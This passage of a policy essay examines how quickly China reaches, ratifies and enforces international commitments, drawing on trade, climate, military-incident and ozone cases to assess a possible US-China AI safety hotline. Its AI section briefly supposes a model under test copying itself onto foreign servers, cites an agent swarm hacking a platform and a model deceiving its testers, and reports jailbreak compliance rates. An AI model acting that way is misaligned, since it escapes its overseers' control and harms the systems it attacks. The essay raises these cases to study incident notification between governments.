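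Clinton telephoned Jiang on 16 October and again on 6 November. Jiang replaced Zhu as head of the Party's finance and economics group, the forerunner of the commission whose office He Lifeng now runs. Jiang also called an emergency meeting on the WTO for the night of 9 November, and the final round of talks began the next morning. The talks nearly collapsed twice, and Zhu met the American negotiators on 13 and 15 November to help settle the remaining issues. The two sides signed on the afternoon of 15 November.

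The signature came 222 days after Clinton's refusal, but the final round took only six days. Most of those seven months went to repairing political damage, much of which Clinton had caused.

A small circle of leaders can decide quickly, as long as nothing goes wrong between the decision and the signature. Lai argues that the deal succeeded because such a circle bypassed the bureaucracy and restrained the media, so opponents could delay it but not stop it. This is convincing about November, but in April the same secrecy meant that angry ministries learned the terms from a foreign government's website, and the leaders then spent months calming them.

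### Climate commitments from 2014 to 2020

The 2014 climate announcement with the United States took nine months. In February, the American negotiator Todd Stern called his counterpart Xie Zhenhua to ask whether a joint statement was possible, according to the South China Morning Post's *How a deal was sealed*. Landler (2014) reported that President Barack Obama also wrote to Xi to propose a joint approach.

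For months the Americans saw little movement. In late September, Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli met Obama in New York and brought a message from Xi to get the deal done, American officials said in a report carried by The Irrawaddy. China's targets were still under negotiation as Obama prepared to fly to Beijing, according to Politico's *The climate deal that almost wasn’t* (2014). On 12 November, about seven weeks after the New York meeting, the two presidents announced in Beijing that China intended its emissions to peak around 2030. Xi therefore seems to have approved the deal before his negotiators had settled the numbers, and Obama's visit gave both sides a deadline.

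It also helped that Xie was a vice-chairman of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that had refused fixed targets at Copenhagen in 2009. It was the agency most likely to object, and it was already represented in the negotiations. The announcement also needed no ratification because it was a political commitment.

On 22 September 2020, Xi told the UN General Assembly that China would aim for carbon neutrality by 2060. The pledge surprised almost everyone, including Chinese specialists. *The secret origins of China's 40-year plan to end carbon emissions* (2020), a Bloomberg report, found that climate scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing had quietly spent more than a year modelling ways to reach that goal. Most of those who had shaped earlier climate decisions knew nothing about it, according to more than a dozen interviews with industry groups, environmentalists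 and government researchers.

So the pledge surprised the public, but it was not especially quick to prepare. Nobody outside Xi's circle knows when he decided. In the interview reprinted by Energy Bulletin, Xie, who had led the work, said only that "it seems our proposals had some impact".

Because few people knew about the carbon neutrality pledge in advance, the fossil fuel industry, which the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Unpacking China's 2060 carbon neutrality pledge* describes as a politically powerful lobby, had little chance to oppose it. Coal companies and provinces had to be persuaded afterwards, when opposing the target meant opposing Xi. If China committed to an AI agreement in the same way, its laboratories and regulators might learn of the promise on the same day as foreigners.

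### How long the formalities take

| Commitment | Reaching it | Completing the formalities |
|---|---|---|
| WTO terms with the United States | Late February to 15 November 1999: nearly 9 months | Membership on 11 December 2001: almost 25 months |
| 2014 climate announcement | February to 12 November 2014: 9 months | None |
| Paris Agreement | Adopted by all parties on 12 December 2015 | Ratified on 3 September 2016: nearly 9 months |
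| 2060 pledge | More than a year of preparation, announced 22 September 2020 | Submitted to the UN in late October 2021: 13 months |

These intervals are weak evidence of how fast the legislature can work. China signed the Paris Agreement in April 2016, and the NPC Standing Committee ratified it on 3 September, the day before the Group of 20 summit opened in Hangzhou. Xi and Obama gave their countries' documents to the UN secretary-general in Hangzhou on the day of the vote. They had promised in March to join that year. The committee normally meets every two months, so it could probably have voted earlier and most likely waited for the summit.

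The legislature can even act before an agreement's terms are settled, as it did for China's WTO accession. In August 2000, more than a year before the terms were complete, the NPC Standing Committee authorised the State Council to finish the talks and sign, and left final approval to the president. When China signed in Doha on 11 November 2001, Jiang ratified at once, and membership followed 30 days later. Agreements with other members, such as the European Union and Mexico, and drafting in Geneva took up most of the two-year wait.

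The 2060 pledge needed no vote, but 13 months passed before China formally submitted it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2021) noted that the major targets in the accompanying 2030 plan had not changed since Xi announced them in December 2020. There was apparently little left to negotiate, yet China did not send the documents until two days before a UN climate summit opened. The formal steps for all three commitments followed the diplomatic calendar. A foreign government that wants a quick ratification should probably attach it to a summit that Xi cares about.

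### The EP-3 collision

A US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off Hainan island on 1 April 2001, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on Hainan, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days.

Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador, tried to reach the foreign ministry that Sunday, but it would not take the embassy's calls. At about nine in the evening, the ministry urgently summoned him. Prueher recalls in an oral history by The Wire China (2026) that by then it had chosen an official to deal with him and prepared its accusations and its demands for an apology and reparations.

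The Los Angeles Times (2001) attributed part of the delay to the Chinese bureaucracy essentially closing on Sundays. But The Wire China, citing President George W. Bush's memoir, reports that Bush needed about 12 attempts over several days to reach Jiang, which a weekend doesn't explain.

Beijing was silent partly because it did not know what had happened. Dennis Blair, who then commanded US forces in the Pacific, told The Wire China that he learned more at a seminar in Beijing several years later. Beijing had received five reports from Hainan, including separate ones from the navy, the army, the senior Party official and the governor, and they all differed. Chinese participants confirmed to Blair that they hadn't worked out what to do.

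The military's version of the collision became the official one. Mulvenon argues in *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis* that the military's report probably passed through several layers of the PLA before any civilian saw it. Civilians may not have seen it until it reached the Politburo Standing Committee. Without independent information, civilian leaders had little choice but to blame the Americans entirely, and this rigid position probably prolonged the crisis. Mulvenon infers the report's route from the PLA's structure and has no record of the reports.

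An eyewitness account fits his argument. Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, told The Wire China (2026) about a meeting at which Prueher, a former navy pilot, explained why China's version of events was physically impossible. The foreign ministry officials looked shocked, and Moriarty thought they were realising that the PLA had deceived them.

Prueher could also get messages to Jiang without going through the foreign ministry. An aide to Jiang had given him the names of two men who could relay them accurately. One was Dai Bingguo, who later directed the Commission Office. Prueher had met both men for tea before the collision, so he did not have to introduce himself during the crisis.

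### The unanswered call after the balloon

On 4 February 2023, the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had spent several days over the United States. The Pentagon immediately requested a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but China refused, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s defense minister snubs US counterpart over balloon shooting* (2023).

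China explained its refusal nearly a week later. A defence ministry spokesman said Washington had shot down what Beijing called a civilian airship and so had failed to create the "due atmosphere" for a conversation, as reported by Mo (2023) in *China rejects US call for phone talks*. Wei could not have settled much anyway, because he had left the Central Military Commission the previous October and was waiting for a successor.

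### Why officials stay silent

One explanation for unanswered hotline calls is that officials are not allowed to speak before the top leaders decide what to say. An official who answers has to say something. Even a statement of fact can become China's position, and the fact may turn out to be wrong or secret. Officials can be punished for making decisions that belong to the centre, so it is safer for them not to answer until instructions arrive. Issuing instructions requires an agreed account of the facts, consultation among agencies and a decision by someone who may be asleep or travelling.

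Several observers support this view. The American Foreign Policy Council argues that nobody in the PLA will answer without Party authorisation. Victor Cha, a former White House official quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, says that nobody wants to take bad news to the top. Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's analysis of China in 2001, told The Wire China that his Chinese contacts say their system "does not allow for that kind of free play". Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, point out that a junior official who talked directly to Washington could also face charges of foreign influence.

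A call on a military hotline takes time to arrange, even when both sides want it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes four stages: notification, agreement to talk, scheduling and the talk itself. China has 48 hours to respond, so the hotline does not guarantee immediate contact.

The rival explanation is that Beijing stays silent on purpose. Wang Xue, a scholar at Nanjing University, writes that China refuses and delays calls to show resolve and exert pressure. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, made a similar accusation to the US Senate after the balloon incident, saying that China opens and closes channels to show pleasure or displeasure (Fortune, 2023). Chinese strategists also worry that a reliable hotline would encourage more American surveillance flights by making them less risky. Freeman and McFarland therefore say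 that, to Beijing, hotlines are like seatbelts for speeding drivers.

China does talk when it sees a reason to, which is the best evidence that its silence at other times is deliberate. In autumn 2020, the American general Mark Milley used the defence line to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not start a crisis before the election. Chinese and Indian officers have at least six hotlines along their disputed border, where battalion and brigade commanders can call each other immediately, without the 48-hour procedure.

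The EP-3 case fits the instructions explanation better. If their government had been showing resolve, Blair's Chinese sources had no obvious reason to claim it was confused, which is more embarrassing. The balloon call looks more like a deliberate refusal, because the balloon had been in the news for days, so Beijing had time to prepare a response, and the reason it later gave was political. Milley's call is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because unofficial intermediaries had already told the Pentagon what was worrying Beijing, and neither side needed an answer within the hour.

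The two explanations also reinforce each other. If the leaders find silence useful, they have little reason to let anyone break it, so the officials below them will stay silent even when the leaders would prefer a quick reply. The Jamestown Foundation advises reading an unanswered call as a sign that Beijing sees no immediate threat of escalation, but this is risky, because in 2001 Beijing was silent while officials were still comparing five reports.

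Chinese crisis management may have improved since then. The hosts of Blair's seminar proudly presented a new system for it. Xi's control of foreign policy should also speed up decisions once a question reaches him, because he doesn't need three days of meetings to build a consensus. But his control also means fewer people can act before he hears of a problem. Moriarty also worries about who would tell Xi an unpleasant truth.

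### A warning about a dangerous AI model

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, an AI model being tested in Hangzhou copies itself onto rented servers in several countries, including the United States. The laboratory tells its regulator, which asks the security ministries whether the details are secret. Someone then has to decide whether He Lifeng's office or Wang Yi's should take the matter to Xi. If this took as long as the foreign ministry took to meet Prueher, Washington would not hear about it until that afternoon. By then the model might have spread much further, and American officials might have found it themselves and mistaken it for a Chinese attack.

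Even without a delay, either country could misread a technical failure as an attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this could happen because the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident requires notice.

Beijing might just as easily be the one receiving a warning. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If such a swarm were heading for Chinese hospitals, the official who received an American warning would need to already have permission to pass it straight to the people who run the hospitals' networks. Asking first whether accepting the warning conceded anything to Washington would leave them less time to respond.

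Existing hotlines don't give that permission. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, said in an interview with Mishra (2024), in *China*, that messages on the presidential and defence lines first reach a telecommunications directorate in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound. The directorate then decides which military body should get the defence messages. It could receive an AI alert at any hour, but its operators could hardly judge what the alert meant.

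Zhao also describes a more promising precedent. The American military's space operations centre can warn its Chinese counterpart directly when two satellites are about to collide, without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy. The warnings are narrow and technical, and they don't require either government to admit fault. Zhao does not report how often the line has been used or how quickly the Chinese side responds, so the precedent is better evidence that Beijing will accept this kind of direct line than that it works.

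An AI channel could use the same approach if Xi, or a commission acting for him, approved standing instructions in advance. Party rules leave room for this, because lower bodies need not ask again about something a higher body has clearly answered. The instructions would have to separate messages that only convey information from those that commit China to something. One possible division is this:

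| Message | Who could send it without asking |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement that an alert has arrived | The duty officer |
| Facts from an agreed list, such as when the incident began and whether the model is contained | The senior technical official on duty |
| A request that the other side shut down servers or preserve evidence | A named vice-minister |
| An apology, an accusation or an offer to negotiate | Nobody without Xi's approval |

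The acknowledgement may be the most valuable item on the list. Freeman and McFarland discuss a proposal by Christian Ruhl, who studies global risks, for a text-based hotline that lets officials confirm receipt without formally replying. A junior official could then reassure the other side without committing China to anything. Text also leaves a written record showing that the official said only what the instructions allowed.

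To share the facts, the senior technical official would need advance clearance under the secrecy law and written protection against punishment for a false alarm. Zhu's experience in 1999 suggests that prior approval alone may not be enough.

The duty office would have to be in an organization that receives incident reports early. One candidate is CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, which already exchanges reports of cyberattacks with foreign counterparts. CNCERT would still need a rule requiring laboratories to report to it, and the Central Military Commission would have to issue separate instructions for accidents in military laboratories. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, incident classes and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. All of these would have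 to be in place before the first alert.

Washington would probably never see the standing instructions, but it could check whether they exist by sending test alerts, much as American and Soviet operators exchanged test messages on their hotline every hour. If a Chinese duty officer acknowledged the alerts within minutes, including at night and on public holidays, somebody would clearly have given that officer authority to answer.

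Even if tests of the line succeed, Beijing could still order it closed after an American arms sale to Taiwan, as it has suspended military contacts before. It would have less reason to close a technical channel that gets little publicity than to cancel a call between ministers, and closing the channel would also cut China off from warnings about American models. The two governments could agree in advance to keep the AI line open when other contacts stop, though China would have to give up a form of pressure it has used since at least 1999.

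## How a Party decision becomes compliance

When the Party centre approves an international agreement, many offices and companies that had no part in the decision must carry it out. The Party is good at making its own officials follow instructions that their superiors can check, but much worse at controlling conduct that nobody measures and people it does not employ.

### From a central document to a factory

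The Party's General Office usually issues decisions as central documents, often jointly with its counterpart in the State Council. Ministries, provinces, cities and counties then write their own documents to apply them, so an instruction can reach every county in China. But central documents tend to set goals and leave the methods open, so each level can interpret them in the way that suits it. Some are also secret, and companies that haven't seen them can't follow them.

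Inside a ministry, the Party group controls the agenda and many appointments, so it can make a reluctant department carry out the centre's decisions. It cannot give orders to another ministry. Its members are mostly the minister and vice-ministers, who tend to share their ministry's interests, so the centre relies on them to enforce decisions that may go against those interests.

The Party constitution requires a Party organisation in any company with at least three Party members, so small workshops may have none. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does, and its secretary usually chairs the board, so the central leadership can in effect order the company to act. In a private company, the committee is supposed to guide the business and supervise its compliance with the law, but it has no formal right to overrule the owner.

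Local officials pay close attention to their performance reviews. Their superiors set yearly targets, and missing the most important ones can cancel out good results on everything else. A treaty duty that isn't among the targets gets little attention. Targets work for things a superior can count, though officials may meet the number in a way that defeats its purpose. In 2010, for example, some local governments cut off electricity to factories and even homes to meet a five-year energy-saving target before the deadline.

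The figures in these reviews often come from the officials under review, which is one reason Beijing also sends inspection teams. Political inspectors examine ministries, provinces and state companies. Since 2015, environmental inspectors have made similar visits, usually for about a month, and they can get local officials punished. But inspectors find only what they know to look for, and a factory owner who knows they are coming can shut the factory until they leave.

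The final threat is discipline. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection can end an official's career, and the state supervisory commission that shares its staff can detain officials for months without access to a lawyer. Neither body can act until someone notices a violation. Fear of punishment also changes how officials work. Teets (2024) describes a shift under Xi from policy experiments to strict implementation, and from involving the public to formalism, in which officials carry out the formal steps of a policy without much regard for its results.

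### Fragmented authoritarianism

In 1988, the American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg published *Policy Making in China*, a study of how China made energy decisions, including those about the Three Gorges Dam. They found that below the top leaders, authority was split among agencies that had to bargain because none could command the others. This model became known as *fragmented authoritarianism*.

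Much of the problem is that a ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other binding orders. Local offices also belong to two structures, which The Diplomat (2022) describes as a vertical one that runs down from each ministry (*tiao*) and a horizontal one within each province, city or county (*kuai*). A county environment office belonged to both, but the county government paid its staff and chose its head. If the worst polluter was also the biggest taxpayer, the office had good reason to go easy on it.

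A central order can weaken at several points as it passes from ministries to provinces to counties. The ministries first bargain over what it means. On climate policy, according to Chatham House, the planning agency prefers quotas for renewable energy while the environment ministry wants cuts in total emissions, and agencies that share responsibility for a policy "effectively have mutual veto power". Provinces then adapt the result to their own economies, and counties enforce the parts they can afford.

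Xi has tried to reduce this bargaining. He has strengthened the Party's commissions, and in 2016 his government began moving environmental monitoring and inspection from county to provincial control. The Japan Forum on International Relations argues that such top-down reforms cast doubt on the old model.

In *Beyond Fragmentation*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Monique Taylor and Jeremy Garlick propose "flexible authoritarianism", in which the leadership sets broad goals and lets companies, ministries and officers pursue them as they see fit within unwritten limits. Those who overstep the limits lose their positions. One of their examples is CEFC, a private company that was supposed to promote Chinese interests in the Czech Republic. A state-owned company replaced it after its senior figures were accused of corruption and it failed to deliver promised investments.

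This theory is hard to test because Taylor and Garlick treat many apparent inconsistencies as deliberate attempts to disorient rivals, so almost no amount of inconsistent behavior could count against it. Their cases also include building islands in the South China Sea and securing energy abroad, which the officers and companies involved had their own reasons to want. Keeping a promise to stop doing something profitable is a harder test of central control.

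Other observers still see limits. The Diplomat's *The Power* (2023) argues that even Xi, the most powerful leader since Mao, cannot fully implement his preferences. Scholars quoted by CKGSB, a business school in Beijing, deny that lower agencies are merely tools of the top leaders. The two sides are partly describing different things. Officials may no longer dare to resist Xi openly, but that doesn't give Beijing better information about what happens locally, for example in a workshop in Shandong.

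### The return of a banned gas

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used for cooling and making insulating foam. It destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. In 1991, China joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out such gases, and it later reported that it had ended CFC production by 2010.

In May 2018, the American atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2013 (Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*), and they suspected new production in East Asia.

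A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used measurements from two stations downwind, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma in southern Japan, where concentrations jump whenever polluted air passes over. They used weather data to work out where that air had been, and then which pattern of emissions would best explain the measurements. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. This increase, most of which came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, explained roughly 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The monitoring network had too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

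Two further papers, summarised in NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), found that emissions had since dropped sharply. These are the revised estimates, in tonnes a year:

| Period | Eastern China | World |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 7,200 ± 1,500 | 56,000 ± 10,000 |
| 2014–2017 (world: to 2018) | 15,000 ± 4,000 | 70,000 ± 10,000 |
| 2019 | 5,000 ± 1,000 | 52,000 ± 10,000 |

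Old foam also leaks CFC-11. *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) argues that other researchers have underestimated this leakage and so overestimated illegal production. It may be right about part of the global total, but leaking foam would hardly explain why eastern China's emissions fell by two thirds within a few years. It also doesn't explain why emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, a common by-product, followed a similar pattern there.

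The case is good evidence that a commitment by the Party centre does not guarantee local compliance. Beijing almost certainly wanted to comply with the treaty, which also gave it money to convert factories. Yang explains that inspectors closely watched the 50 or so licensed producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, but the foam industry consists of many small firms. The CFC-11 reached these firms already blended with other ingredients, so only a chemical test could detect it. Regulators had not expected the gas to return and lacked the equipment and procedures to find it.

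Factories could also save money by using the banned chemical CFC-11. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, suggested that stricter building standards from 2012 and the phase-out of a substitute chemical had raised the price of legal ingredients. If so, Beijing's policies had made it more profitable to break the ban. One factory owner in Shandong said he had learned only the year before that CFC-11 harmed the atmosphere, according to BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories*.

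Fragmented authoritarianism only partly explains this case. No ministry or province is known to have defended the gas, so bargaining explains little. The main failure was that nobody tested the foam. Almost all of this happened under Xi, whose centralisation of power did not prevent it.

The other lesson is more encouraging, because China took corrective action once outsiders had detected the problem. At first, Chinese delegates at a treaty meeting in July 2018 denounced an EIA report, based on covert inquiries and tests, as "baseless accusations". But the same month, the environment ministry demolished two hidden CFC-11 plants, one of them behind a seafood workshop. It then inspected 1,172 companies between August and October and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000), according to UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019).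 In November, Chinese delegates admitted that their monitoring system was "extremely weak". From June 2019, ministry teams working in two-week shifts watched all 16 plants that produce carbon tetrachloride.

Enforcement may not have caused the whole fall. Eastern China's emissions had already dropped partway from their earlier peak to the 2019 level in 2018, although the national campaign started only that August. Production may have begun to drop before the scientists published anything, perhaps because other environmental inspections were closing small factories.

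The quantities seized were also far smaller than the extra emissions. Chinese authorities seized 84 tonnes in CFC-11 cases between 2010 and mid-2018, according to a count in China Daily. That is about 1 percent of a single year's extra emissions. China ended the violation but never publicly accepted its size. *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used* (Hou, 2019) reported that, as late as May 2019, a centre under the environment ministry called significant use in China "impossible".

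The case of a second gas, HFC-23, shows that detection is sometimes not enough. HFC-23 is a very powerful greenhouse gas, mostly a by-product of making a refrigerant. China reported that from 2018 its producers were destroying 99.8 percent of it. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) checked that claim against air measurements from Gosan. Eastern China's emissions fell from about 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 in 2023, but in 2022 they were still about 4,300 tonnes higher than China had reported for the whole country. Adam and colleagues say other sources could explain some of the gap, though probably not much.

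One possible reason for the difference is who broke the rules. Beijing could blame CFC-11 emissions on small illegal workshops. HFC-23 comes mainly from established chemical plants whose reports the government has already endorsed, so correcting them would embarrass the regulator as well as the companies. This is speculation, but an AI agreement that relies on reports from a few large developers could have the same problem.

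### The armed forces and the 2007 satellite test

These civilian channels mostly do not extend to the People's Liberation Army, which has its own Party committees, political officers and discipline inspectors. An environment or industry ministry cannot inspect a military base, and the foreign ministry may not know what the military is about to do.

On 11 January 2007, China destroyed one of its old weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, with a missile. The United States asked China for an explanation, received no substantive answer and made the test public on 18 January. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he had seen only the foreign reports. The ministry publicly confirmed the test on 23 January, although it had apparently told an American envoy two or three days earlier. China had broken no treaty, but its diplomats had long campaigned for a ban on weapons in space.

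Many observers concluded that the diplomats had not known. A commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2007) argued that the military had kept the foreign ministry "entirely in the dark". The same may have happened in 2004, when a Chinese nuclear submarine crossed Japanese waters. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Motives and Implications Behind China's ASAT Test*, interviews in Beijing strongly suggested that the navy had not told the ministry beforehand.

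Mulvenon, in *Rogue Warriors?*, considered three possibilities about Hu Jintao: that he knew nothing, that he knew about the programme but not the date of the test, or that he knew about the test and misjudged the reaction. Mulvenon found the second most plausible. An analyst quoted by The Space Review thought the leaders had argued about the programme years earlier. Since nobody abroad had objected to the first tests, this one could have been a minor item on the Standing Committee's agenda.

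*A Different View of China's ASAT Test* (Lewis, Kulacki and Hitchens, 2007) draws partly on conversations with Chinese specialists. In its account, engineers drove the programme, and the test took place when the technology was ready. Officials had probably heard that the debris would raise the risk to any other satellite by only about 1 percent, which sounds small to an engineer. Many Chinese came to see the test as a mistake. The specialists were close to the programme and had some interest in presenting the test as a technical matter, but their account explains why Beijing had no statement prepared.

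Most likely, the top leaders had approved the programme and few or no diplomats knew when the test would happen. The ministry's 12 days of silence don't prove that it was ignorant, since a spokesman who knew about a secret test would have needed permission to discuss it. If this reading is right, the military did not disobey the Party, because the Party had never told it to consult the diplomats who would have to explain the test abroad. A promise about military AI would have the same weakness unless the Central Military Commission issued its own order to carry it out.

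### What the Party can make AI developers do

Hadfield and Clark (2026) remark in passing in *Regulatory Markets* that state-capitalist economies like China's do not share the democracies' problem of limited influence over industry. The foam makers are one reason to doubt this, though Beijing has far more influence over a large AI company than over a workshop.

The Party's main formal power over AI companies is that the Cyberspace Administration can refuse to register a public-facing model or order it offline. The large internet companies also have Party committees, and in some of them the state holds a small stake with special rights. In 2021, for example, a fund linked to the regulator took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. Officials can also influence access to chips, state contracts and foreign travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025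 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

Evidence from 2025 suggests these levers work well for visible conduct. In a campaign that began that April, the regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products within about three months. When a rule on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September, the largest platforms had labels ready. That month, the regulator also reportedly told big technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, a difficult order for companies short of computing power.

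Instructions work less well when a company can't do what officials want. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, the authorities encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei chips, the Financial Times reported. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model.

Developers also seem to put more work into what the regulator checks. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published results from its tests of DeepSeek's models. The models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models tested. When testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The testers worked for a rival government, and the exact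 figures depend on which models they chose, but the pattern fits the regulator's focus on political content.

Legislators have started to widen the rules. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives developers few specific duties, so it is weak evidence that Beijing can control dangerous capabilities.

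Duties that apply when a company releases a model to the public would be the easiest to enforce. If registration included a test for dangerous capabilities, a company that skipped it would risk losing its whole domestic market. Beijing could also stop a company from publishing a particular model's weights, the files needed to run it, but it would have to act before publication because it cannot recall files that people have already downloaded.

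Reporting accidents would be harder. Since November 2025, companies that run networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. This rule probably covers a model that breaks into a hospital's computers, but is much less likely to cover one that deceives its testers inside a laboratory. Only a few employees would know about the deception, and their employer would have strong reasons to keep quiet. Chemical companies responded to the CFC-11 affair with a hotline and rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for information about illegal production. AI laboratories would need something similar, with protection for employees who use it.

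Like the foam makers, small companies that modify published models would be hard to supervise, because there are many of them and an inspector would have to test each product to know what it can do.

Limits on what the leading laboratories do internally would probably be the hardest to enforce. The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so the regulator has no routine reason to examine them. Officials could count chips and measure electricity use, but neither would show whether a laboratory is letting an AI system improve its successor. Scientists could check China's reports about CFC-11 by measuring the gas in the air over Jeju, but they have no comparable way to check a training run.

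Local officials would have little reason to help enforce a limit on AI research, because AI companies bring investment and prestige. In July 2025, Xi publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He evidently thought too many were doing so. A limit would require the same officials to slow down the companies they had competed to attract.

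## How long Chinese commitments last

China's record of keeping international commitments is more mixed than the Party's control over them would suggest. Officials carry out a commitment only while the Party centre wants them to, and the leadership that accepted it can also drop it. In theory, Chinese promises should therefore be quick to obtain but unlikely to last. In practice, China has officially maintained its halt on nuclear testing under three successive leaders, but it has dismissed as history a treaty meant to protect Hong Kong's way of life until 2047.

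### Veto players

The argument that Chinese commitments are fragile draws on the work of the political scientist George Tsebelis. His *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is required to change the status quo. A new law needs only the parliament's agreement in Greece, but in the United States it normally needs that of the House, the Senate and the president. The more veto players a country has, and the further apart their preferences are, the harder it is to change a policy.

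Tsebelis measures how hard a policy is to change by the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to it. Suppose a rule gives laboratories 72 hours to report an AI accident, and each player prefers whichever limit is closest to its own ideal. A security ministry with an ideal of 24 hours would accept any limit below 72. An industry ministry with an ideal of 60 would accept only limits between 48 and 72, so if both must agree, the new limit has to fall in that range. If a third ministry with an ideal of 80 must also agree, no new limit satisfies all three, and the rule stays as it is.

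Some players make no difference. For example, a planning agency that preferred 40 hours would accept anything that the security and industry ministries could agree on. Tsebelis would say that the two ministries "absorb" the agency, and he doesn't count such players.

A Chinese treaty that needs ratification formally has three veto players: the State Council, the NPC Standing Committee and the president. They probably count as one, because the president and the heads of the other two all sit on the Politburo Standing Committee. Tsebelis likewise counts one veto player in a hypothetical United States where a single disciplined party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency.

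The number of veto players also depends on how a committee votes. A committee that decides by majority counts as one veto player, but if everyone must agree, each member is one. Hu Jintao's Standing Committee decided by consensus, which is closer to requiring everyone's agreement, whereas Xi Jinping can probably decide alone. The theory therefore predicts that Chinese policy has become easier to reverse since 2012.

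China's handling of Covid-19 fits that prediction. In October 2022, the Party congress endorsed "zero-Covid", the policy of mass testing and lockdowns that Xi had closely identified himself with. On 7 December, after street protests and as infections rose, the government dropped most of it.

*Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* summarises the usual conclusion that countries with more veto players are better at committing to a policy and worse at adapting it. But the theory is about how easily a policy can change, and a leader who can change a policy may not want to. Since June 1989, China has had three general secretaries, while the US presidency has changed parties six times. One veto player who stays for a decade or more may keep a promise longer than several who are regularly replaced.

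*Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability* (2008) challenges the trade-off more directly, arguing that people who deal with each other repeatedly may learn to cooperate well enough to keep policy both stable and adaptable. That could apply to a Chinese leadership that expects to need the same trading partners for years.

It is also hard to establish who the veto players are and what they want, which is one of the problems Ganghof (2003) discusses in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*. Tsebelis leaves influential ministers and army officers out of his basic count because they have veto power only in some countries. In China, they could matter a great deal. If Xi wouldn't accept a limit on a weapon without his generals' support, the generals would have an informal veto.

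### What can hold a commitment in place

Ratification makes leaving a treaty more public but rarely makes it impossible. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, for example, the nuclear test ban treaty would let a country withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

A treaty can also require both sides to agree before it ends, which gives the foreign government a legal veto. China's 1961 alliance with North Korea has such a clause. The North Korean premier was due in China for the treaty's 65th anniversary in July 2026, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 9, 2026*. The alliance obliges China to help if North Korea is attacked, a promise Beijing might well not make today. But China has never had to fight under the treaty, so the treaty's age is weak evidence of what China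 would do in a war.

Domestic law assigns duties to officials and lets regulators impose penalties, so a commitment written into law can continue without much attention from top leaders. The law offers less protection if those leaders change their minds, because they also control the legislature.

Party documents can also help commitments last. The congress that meets every five years approves a report that officials study and cite, and five-year plans turn some promises into targets and budgets. In a 2024 article translated by Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter on the Party's main newspaper, Wang Yi pointed out that both the Party and state constitutions now contain China's commitment to peaceful development. He also listed carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative as a task for Chinese diplomacy. An official who wants to work on AI safety can cite that line when asking for staff.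 But a phrase as broad as "peaceful development" rules out very little, and China abandoned zero-Covid less than two months after the congress endorsed it.

While Xi is in power, his personal prestige probably protects a promise he has made better than any document could, because no minister can easily argue that a commitment Xi made in person was a mistake. But Xi can reinterpret the commitment himself, and a successor may feel less attached to it.

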